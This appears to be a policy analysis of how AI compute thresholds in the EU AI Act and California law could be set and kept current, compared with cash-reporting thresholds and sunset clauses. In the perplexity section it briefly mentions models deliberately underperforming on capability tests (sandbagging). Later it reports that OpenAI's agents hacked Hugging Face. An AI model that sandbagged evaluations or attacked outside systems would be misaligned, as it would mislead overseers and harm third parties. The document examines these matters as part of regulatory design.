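Kumar and Manning forecast that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals for those years extend from 6 to 35. Fixed thresholds cover more new models each year, as the differences between their yearly medians show:

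| New models covered, median | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a third of the largest run | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| At least a thirtieth of the largest run | 22 | 24 | 23 |
| Above 10^26 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Above 10^25 | 32 | 40 | 48 |

(The third and the thirtieth are approximate.) A steady count would help a regulator decide how many people to hire, though an office that expects 15 models might receive 6 or 35.

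The steadiness comes largely from the forecast's own assumptions. Suppose the largest run takes 20% of all the compute used for training in a year. Models within a factor of ten of it take 90%, and they average 30% of its size. The number of these models is

0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3) = 15

The total amount of compute cancels out, so quadrupling it does not change the count. But if the largest run took only 10% of the total, there would be 30 models. The count depends on how far one developer is ahead of the others. Kumar and Manning let the largest run's share vary from roughly 5% to 50%, which probably explains much of the wide interval.

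Past counts were less steady than the forecast medians. The number of models within a factor of ten was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four were within the method's ranges for those years, but the 2021 figure was about twice the median. For 2024 the method gives 31, because Kumar and Manning treated GPT-4o as that year's largest model, and it used less compute than Google's Gemini Ultra had in 2023. When the largest runs stop growing, other developers catch up, so a frontier-relative threshold also covers more models.

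Adopting such a rule now could raise some thresholds and lower others. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run, used 5 × 10^26 operations. A tenth of that is 5 × 10^25, which is five times the European threshold but half the one in California and New York.

### Cost, number of developers, efficiency and capability

A cost threshold covers any training run that costs more than a set amount, such as $50 million. The number of operations that amount buys rises about 1.35-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the threshold excludes companies that would cross a fixed compute threshold only because computing got cheaper. Coverage still grows as budgets do, and budget growth accounts for most of the increase in training compute.

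Cost is also harder to measure than operations. A company that owns its chips might report a lower cost than one that rents them, which is why California's vetoed SB 1047 used the market price of cloud computing. A dollar threshold would also need to be adjusted for inflation, or its real value would slowly fall.

Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing lets more companies train a model with 10^25 operations but doesn't change how risky that model is. A regulator who raises the threshold because computing has become cheaper spares those companies a burden but accepts more risk. The European AI Act requires the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect this wording reflects a misunderstanding.

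A regulator with a small staff might prefer to cover a fixed number of developers, such as the ten with the largest training runs. The models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025 came from 12 developers, so this rule would have covered most of them. But because the rule ignores how dangerous the models are, it would cover ten companies even if all their models were harmless, and it would miss an eleventh whose model was dangerous. A company could also come under the rule merely because a larger competitor closed, and it could not be sure whether it was covered until it knew what the others had trained.

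Adjusting for algorithmic efficiency lowers the threshold instead of raising it. Effective compute is the compute that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a new model trained with 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25. Keeping the threshold constant in effective compute therefore means lowering it in actual operations.

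If the threshold were indexed to how fast compute requirements fall, the lowest and highest central estimates of that rate would put it at levels about 500 times apart after three years, because differences in the rate compound. Economists disagree about consumer price indexes by only about a percentage point.

Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use or when to test the model, and checking a company's figure could require access to its trade secrets. Companies can use effective compute internally, for example to decide when a model in training needs another safety test. Heim and Koessler think it could one day become for AI what GDP per capita is for economies, if researchers agree on a basket of benchmarks. Even then, a threshold might need to fall at most as fast as efficiency improves,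 and more slowly or not at all if society gets better at handling the capability.

A capability threshold would cover any model that can do certain things, such as finding serious software flaws unaided, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This comes closest to what lawmakers care about. But nobody can test a model until it is at least partly built, so the rule gives little advance notice. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the results, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability.

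### Six rules applied to the same training runs

Four invented developers show how far these rules diverge. Each trains one model a year, and the figures are in units of 10^25 operations:

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| B | 40 | 120 | 300 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In year 1, 10^26 operations cost $50 million. Each year after that, a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations and training methods become three times as efficient. From year 2, developer D also trains on the outputs of A's model, which doubles the capability D gets from the same compute, measured in effective compute.

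The six rules below all cover A and B, and nobody else, in year 1. By year 3 they have separated:

| Rule | Threshold in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Covered in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 operations | 10 | 10 | 10 | A, B, C |
| A tenth of the year's largest run | 10 | 40 | 160 | A, B |
| $50 million in computing | 10 | 13.5 | 18.2 | A, B |
| The two largest developers | 40 | 120 | 300 | A, B |
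| 10^26, adjusted for efficiency | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 | A, B, C, D |
| Capability of an ordinary 10^26 model from year 1 | – | – | – | A, B, C, D |

The frontier-relative threshold has risen 16-fold and the efficiency-adjusted one has fallen ninefold, so they now differ by a factor of 144.

Developer C's budget stays between $40 million and $45 million a year. Cheaper computing alone puts C over the fixed threshold in year 2, but the cost rule doesn't cover it. C's year-3 model has the same effective compute as a year-1 model trained with 1.4 × 10^27 operations (16 × 3 × 3 = 144 units). The frontier, cost and developer rules all exempt this model, although it is more capable than A's first model, which every rule covered.

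The last two rules give different results for Developer D. In year 2 its effective compute is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 units, above the starting level of 10, so a capability test would catch it. The efficiency-adjusted threshold misses it for another year because that rule uses the average improvement in methods and can't account for D's training on A's outputs.

### Objections to following the frontier

If developer A's first model could help someone make a weapon, C's third-year model probably can too, yet a frontier-relative threshold would exempt it. People who hold the relative view of risk can reply that society has had two years to adapt to such models, though this reply is weaker for biological weapons than for hacking. The rule is also easier to defend where exempt models keep some duties. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold still have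 documentation and copyright duties, whereas California's basic duties apply only above 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold as they learn more about which models are risky.

A regulator also has to know how large the largest run is. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 could be off by a factor of 30 either way, so a threshold set at a tenth of it could fall anywhere from 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27. Developers could report their figures in confidence, but a regulator may not hear about runs in other countries or models that a company keeps to itself. Missing a secret run would leave the threshold too low, which is the more cautious error because it covers more models than intended. An exaggerated figure would set the threshold too high and cover fewer. Publishing the threshold could also reveal a trade secret, since anyone could multiply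 it by ten to get the size of the largest run. Rounding the published number would hide some of that detail.

One very large run can exempt every other developer. If A had used 4,000 units in year 3 instead of 1,600, the threshold would have risen to 400 and B would no longer have been covered, even though its run was more than seven times as large as in year 1. A regulator could prevent this by basing the threshold on the second-largest developer's run, which would put it at 30, or by capping its growth at fourfold a year, which would keep it at 160. Both safeguards make the rule more complicated, and the cap would make the threshold lag if runs across the industry grew faster than that.

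### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Capability tests take a lot of work, so a regulator might look for a simpler measure, such as perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every word that could come next. If the words that actually follow had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

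A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better predictions lower the perplexity. A regulator could calculate it with little computing power, provided everyone used the same test passages and divided the text into words in the same way.

Perplexity can miss important gains in capability, though. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it better at planning or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company close to a perplexity threshold could therefore keep improving its model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. It could also make the model worse at predicting the test passages without reducing its useful skills.

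In 2024, Heim and Koessler described a trade-off between technical measures and tests of practical abilities. Technical measures, such as prediction error, change smoothly with compute and are fairly easy to check, but they may be poor indicators of a model's effects in the world. Tests of practical abilities are more relevant, but companies can choose favorable tests or train a model to do badly on them. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

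When test scores are public, commercial pressure limits how much companies deliberately underperform, because low scores also make their models look weak to customers. This pressure doesn't help in areas such as biological weapons, where a low score wouldn't reduce sales. A regulator would need to run its own unpublished tests in those areas.

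## Can review duties and sunset clauses keep a threshold up to date?

Reviews have so far done little to keep these thresholds current. Congress ordered the Treasury to reconsider the $10,000 cash threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury was still working on the review in 2026. The European Commission gained the power to change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in August 2024 but had not used it by December 2026. Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. This forces a decision more reliably than a review duty does, but it can also end reports that most lawmakers want to keep.

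### What happens if nobody acts

An amending power lets an official change a threshold. A review duty requires someone to reconsider it by a certain date. A coverage trigger also requires a review, but only once the threshold covers more than a set number of cases.

Suppose a legislature adopts a $10,000 threshold today, prices rise 3% a year, and nobody does anything further for ten years:

| Design | Threshold after ten years | In today's money |
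|---|---|---|
| Amending power | $10,000 | $7,400 |
| Review duty, due in year five | $10,000 | $7,400 |
| Coverage trigger | $10,000 | $7,400 |
| Annual indexing to prices | $13,400 | $10,000 |
| Sunset in year five | None, because reporting has ended | – |

An amending power, a review duty and a coverage trigger differ only in how much they press officials to review the threshold. All three leave the old number in force until someone changes it, so people who prefer that number can keep it by delaying. Under a sunset clause, the rule expires unless it is renewed, so delay helps people who want no rule at all.

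### The review the Treasury missed

According to GAO, the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, required the Treasury to conduct three overlapping reviews. Section 6205 required a review of whether the dollar thresholds for currency transaction reports (CTRs) should change. Section 6204 covered the reporting requirements as a whole and required the Treasury to propose rules, where appropriate, to cut unnecessary burdens. Section 6216 covered all Bank Secrecy Act regulations and guidance. Congress wanted a report on each review by January 2022.

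GAO found in July 2024 that the threshold report was still missing. The Treasury still described the review as ongoing in 2026, and H.R. 1799 would give it another 360 days to finish. Based on recent filing rates, institutions have filed an estimated 100 million CTRs since the original deadline.

The same act required GAO to report on CTRs by December 2025. GAO published its report on December 11, 2024, a year early. It had no threshold of its own to defend and didn't need to satisfy law enforcement agencies or banks. The Treasury would have had to displease one or the other, and its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) had other large tasks under the same act, including setting up a new register of company owners. Two reports are too few to prove much, but they suggest that someone other than the agency that runs a rule should review it. However, an outside auditor can only recommend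 changes, and the $10,000 threshold is still in force two years after GAO reported.

Congress attached no consequence to missing the deadline. It could have made the threshold start rising with prices if the report was late, which would have given the agencies that favor $10,000 a reason to want the review finished. A report delivered on time might still have concluded that $10,000 was right, but the Treasury would have had to publish its reasons.

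Reviews work better when the person in charge wants a change. President Clinton's six-monthly reviews of the export threshold for computers led to three increases in about a year.

### Europe's duty without a date

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no date and doesn't explain what makes a change necessary. Article 112 is stricter, requiring the Commission to consider once a year whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses.

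The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend limited parts of a law without new legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates the procedure. After the Commission adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The change takes effect if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both say they won't object.

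Once the Commission has proposed a new threshold, a lack of objections helps it pass, whereas an American bill to change the cash threshold needs majorities in both chambers. The European wait of three to six months is still long by the standards of AI. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they grow by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in that time.

The power to make these changes runs for five years from August 1, 2024. Unlike a power under a typical sunset clause, it then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on the power nine months before the end of the period, or by about November 2028.

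Lawmakers thus had the Act open for amendment in 2026, and even reworked the article on this procedure, but left the threshold itself alone.

### Correcting mistakes one model at a time

The AI Act has two ways to correct the threshold's mistakes without changing it. If a model crosses 10^25 but seems harmless, its provider can argue under Article 52 that it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If a model below 10^25 seems dangerous, the Commission can designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its scores on tests and how many people use it. (The annex contains another fixed number. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.)

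These powers suit occasional errors better than a threshold that has become outdated. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026, and 24 of them will exceed 10^26. If the Commission decided that the 53 models in between no longer posed systemic risk, one delegated act could remove the presumption for all of them. Otherwise, providers would have to argue for each model separately, and officials would have to judge up to 53 cases. Some of those models aren't on the European market, but a single act would still take much less work.

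A provider may also have to notify the Commission before training starts, when it can't yet show what the model can do. At that stage, it can at most compare the model with similar ones.

Designation has the opposite problem, because the Commission must find the model first. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin. As training methods improve, more capable models will stay below the threshold, and the unit would have to build a case for designating each one.

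### The Joint Research Centre's framework

The most detailed proposal for updating the threshold is *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published it, but four outside experts wrote it and it does not represent the Commission's position. One of the four, Lennart Heim, also co-wrote the earlier case for using compute as a first filter.

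Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 because they think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They take the relative view of risk, arguing that a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that tracking a fixed level of capability becomes harder as methods improve.

Like Heim and Koessler, the study counts better training methods as a reason to lower the threshold and society's adaptation to AI as a reason to raise it. It adds the regulator's limited capacity as a reason for a higher threshold, which would keep the number of assessments manageable.

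The study gives the most weight to the frontier and to capacity. It treats lowering the threshold as a last resort because a lower one would cover many old models. When a capability spreads to models trained with less compute, the study recommends using other powers instead. If evaluations repeatedly show that the covered models pose little risk, the regulator should raise the threshold.

The threshold also has to last until the next review, so the regulator has to allow for growth in training runs by setting it too high at first. If 10^26 is the right level today and the regulator sets 4 × 10^26 to cover the coming year, models between the two are not covered until the largest training runs reach the higher figure. More frequent reviews make this gap smaller.

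The study isn't entirely consistent about how often to review. Its summary suggests twice a year, with an optional extra review after a breakthrough. A later chapter leans toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would build knowledge and react faster but leave companies less sure of what is coming. Training runs usually take two to six months, so a developer could start a run under one threshold and finish it under another. To reduce that uncertainty, the regulator could publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall.

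Any of these arrangements gives companies a reason to influence the result. A developer could announce a very large training run just before a review to push the threshold up, or delay the announcement to keep it down. The study therefore recommends that the regulator have its own technical staff, and suggests that the regulator might pay for experiments on how fast training methods improve. The experiments most relevant to the threshold are those at the largest scale, which are prohibitively expensive.

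### How well the 10^26 proposal has aged

Erben and colleagues worried that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 by 2026. Their projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range to use in planning a department. Kumar and Manning's median projection for the end of 2026 is 77 models, near the bottom of that range.

The case for 10^26 is stronger when it rests on staffing. Suppose a team of four evaluators needs three months for each model. A unit of 36 evaluators would have nine teams and could evaluate 36 models a year. Kumar and Manning forecast 40 new models above 10^25 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, compared with 23 and 34 above 10^26. With these hypothetical working times, the unit could keep up with a threshold of 10^26 through 2028 but would fall behind almost immediately with 10^25.

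However, raising the threshold automatically at the study's growth rate would have exempted every model with a public compute estimate, at a time when models were becoming much better at hacking. A threshold of 10^26 adopted in mid-2025 and raised four- to fivefold a year would have reached about 10^27 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run, is only 5 × 10^26. This is a good reason to have people review the threshold using current figures from developers, instead of extending a past trend.

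The study also describes a development that no adjustment to the threshold could address. Companies might keep an existing base model and improve it with further training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then rise while total compute stayed almost the same, and a threshold low enough to catch the improved models would also cover a great many ordinary ones. The authors saw no sign of this when they wrote, but they also say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

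### Pressure from France and Germany

In a document dated January 20, months after the Act entered into force, France asked the Commission to review the threshold urgently and update it by August 2, 2025, when the duties began to apply, MLex reported. Germany also wanted a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, writes that the two governments hoped to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. The Commission planned to brief national governments on September 18, 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

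Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update seven months after that meeting. National officials met again as the AI Board on November 18, 2026. The summary in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, includes a stocktaking of technological developments but no change to the threshold. Even a delegated act adopted by the Commission in December 2026 would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

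The Commission has not said publicly why it left the threshold unchanged, but several reasons are plausible. A higher threshold would please companies that want fewer duties, but in 2026 it would also have exempted models just as AI incidents were in the news. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, and in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. A lower threshold would have angered France and Germany, and the Commission did not have to explain keeping the existing one.

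The Commission may also have been waiting for better information. Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce these duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Before then, the office relied heavily on what companies chose to disclose. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several civil society groups object that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

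### California's annual review

California's SB 53 has the firmest review duty of the three AI laws. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions contain the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. The department must consider technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards.

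Unlike the European duty, this one has a date, so anyone can tell when the department has missed it. It also falls on a body that doesn't enforce the law. But the department can only advise, and neither number changes unless the legislature passes a bill.

The annual cycle is slow too. If the legislature adopted a January 2027 recommendation on the same timetable as SB 53, the new threshold would apply from January 2028, and the largest training runs might have grown four- or fivefold by then. The legislature could shorten the delay by letting the department change the threshold within limits, for example by no more than a factor of five a year, but lawmakers would then give up some control over which companies the law covers.

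A change to California's definition would not alter New York's copy, so a review meant to keep one state's threshold current could leave the two states with different thresholds.

### Reviews that start with a count

With a coverage trigger, lawmakers don't have to guess how soon a threshold will become outdated. Suppose a law required a review once more than 50 models exceeded its threshold. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, a threshold of 10^25 would have triggered the review before the end of 2026, and one of 10^26 would do so around the start of 2028. If AI companies ran short of chips and trained fewer large models, the review would come later. A trigger of 20 million CTRs a year would have required a review of the cash threshold in fiscal year 2022.

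The regulator can count the notifications it receives instead of relying on outside estimates of the largest training run, but it needs firm rules about whether a modified model counts as a new one.

A count of covered models can show that a compute threshold covers too many models, but not that it misses equally dangerous ones trained with less compute. The threshold could miss most of the dangerous models while the count stayed well below 50. A second trigger could address this by requiring a review whenever a model below the threshold matched the median covered model on an agreed set of tests. The count is a better signal for cash reports, although growth in population or in the number of shops can trigger a review even if the threshold's real value hasn't fallen.

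A trigger also only starts a review. The Treasury's record suggests that an agency could begin a review when the count passes 20 million and still be writing it five years later.

### Sunsets and who needs whose votes

Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in a chamber of 100 members, where 45 members want reports of cash transactions above $10,000, 30 want them only above $30,000, and 25 want no reports at all. If the $10,000 rule is permanent, a bill to raise the threshold to $30,000 gets 55 votes from the last two groups and fails.

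If the rule is about to expire, the 45 can no longer keep the present number by doing nothing. They need at least 15 votes from the members who want $30,000, and those members can demand a higher threshold in return. The best argument for a sunset is that it makes the people who like the present number defend it or compromise.

But if neither group gives way by the deadline, the reports stop, even though 75 of the 100 members want them in some form. The 25 members who want no reports can get that result by keeping the other two groups from agreeing.

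Each deadline also brings another round of lobbying every few years, which banks and large AI developers can afford more easily than privacy groups or small companies. Companies may put off spending on compliance when they expect a rule to lapse. Legislators facing dozens of expiring provisions may also renew them all in one bill without reading most of them, extending an old threshold without reconsidering it.

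A sunset clause that ends the whole rule is riskier for AI than for cash reporting, although the AI threshold goes out of date much faster. If cash reporting lapsed for six months, investigators' database would have a gap, but banks would still report suspicious transactions and keep their own records. A similar lapse in an AI law could coincide with the release of a model far more capable than any before it, and reviving the law later would not undo whatever the model had already made possible.

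### What has happened when provisions expired

FinCEN's temporary orders are a useful test of sunset clauses because the reporting thresholds they set expire. By law, an order aimed at a particular area lasts at most 180 days unless FinCEN renews it. When FinCEN first renewed its order for money services businesses near the southwest border, it raised the threshold. It later reduced the area covered, and both changes came within 18 months. Businesses had also sued over the first order, so the deadline wasn't the only pressure on FinCEN.

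Sunsets do not always keep surveillance small. The expiry dates on another series of orders made FinCEN revisit the threshold, but it used the occasion to widen coverage. In 2016, FinCEN began requiring title insurers to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. The orders initially covered purchases above $3 million in Manhattan and $1 million in Miami. FinCEN kept renewing them for most of the next decade, added other cities, and in 2018 lowered the threshold to $300,000 in all of them.

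Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act has been renewed, revised and allowed to expire under its sunset clause. The section let the government demand business records in terrorism investigations and was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times with modest changes, while the government secretly used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, the next deadline gave its critics leverage. The provision lapsed on June 1, 2015, and the next day Congress restored it in a form that ended bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal.

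American states have tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. In 1976 Colorado passed a law closing state agencies on set dates unless the legislature renewed them, and dozens of states copied it within a few years. Many later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of time and few important agencies closed. But closures are a poor measure of success, since an agency may reform itself to survive a review.

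None of these cases allows a comparison of similar rules with and without a sunset, so they don't show how much difference the expiry date made. The Section 215 deadline seems to have mattered most once the public knew what was wrong. Inflation rarely causes a scandal, so a sunset on the cash threshold might just produce routine renewals.

### Letting the rule, the number or the data expire

A sunset clause can apply to the whole rule, to its threshold, or to the information the rule has produced. The duty to report ends if the whole rule expires but continues if only the threshold does. In that case, the law has to supply another threshold, or nobody will know who must report.

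The replacement number could come from an index. Congress could provide that the $10,000 threshold becomes $30,000 in five years and rises with prices after that, unless the Treasury publishes a reasoned decision to keep it at $10,000. Reporting would continue without a gap either way. Under such a rule, the threshold would have risen when the Treasury missed its deadline.

The bestCompute replacement would depend on the legislature's view of risk. To cover only the frontier, a legislature could replace 10^26 with a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. A legislature that wanted to cover a fixed level of capability would choose a number lower than 10^26. Either would also need to limit how far the threshold could move, in case the estimates behind it were wrong.

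A sunset on stored data, by contrast, leaves the threshold and the banks' work unchanged. If institutions file 21 million CTRs a year and FinCEN deletes each one after ten years, the database levels off at 210 million reports. With no deletion, it would hold 420 million after 20 years. The limit would reduce the harm from any later function creep, since officials who found a new use for the reports would have fewer old ones to search. But investigators would also lose access to the older reports. They have opened a larger share of the reports from 2014 than of later ones, which suggests that they continue to use some reports as they age.

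For AI models, the equivalent is to let a model's regulated status expire. If the extra duties ended two years after a model's release unless the regulator extended them, they would still apply to only about 88 of the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Officials could concentrate on new models without raising the threshold. The regulator would have to make exceptions for older models that people still use widely or can download, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't lose that ability after two years.
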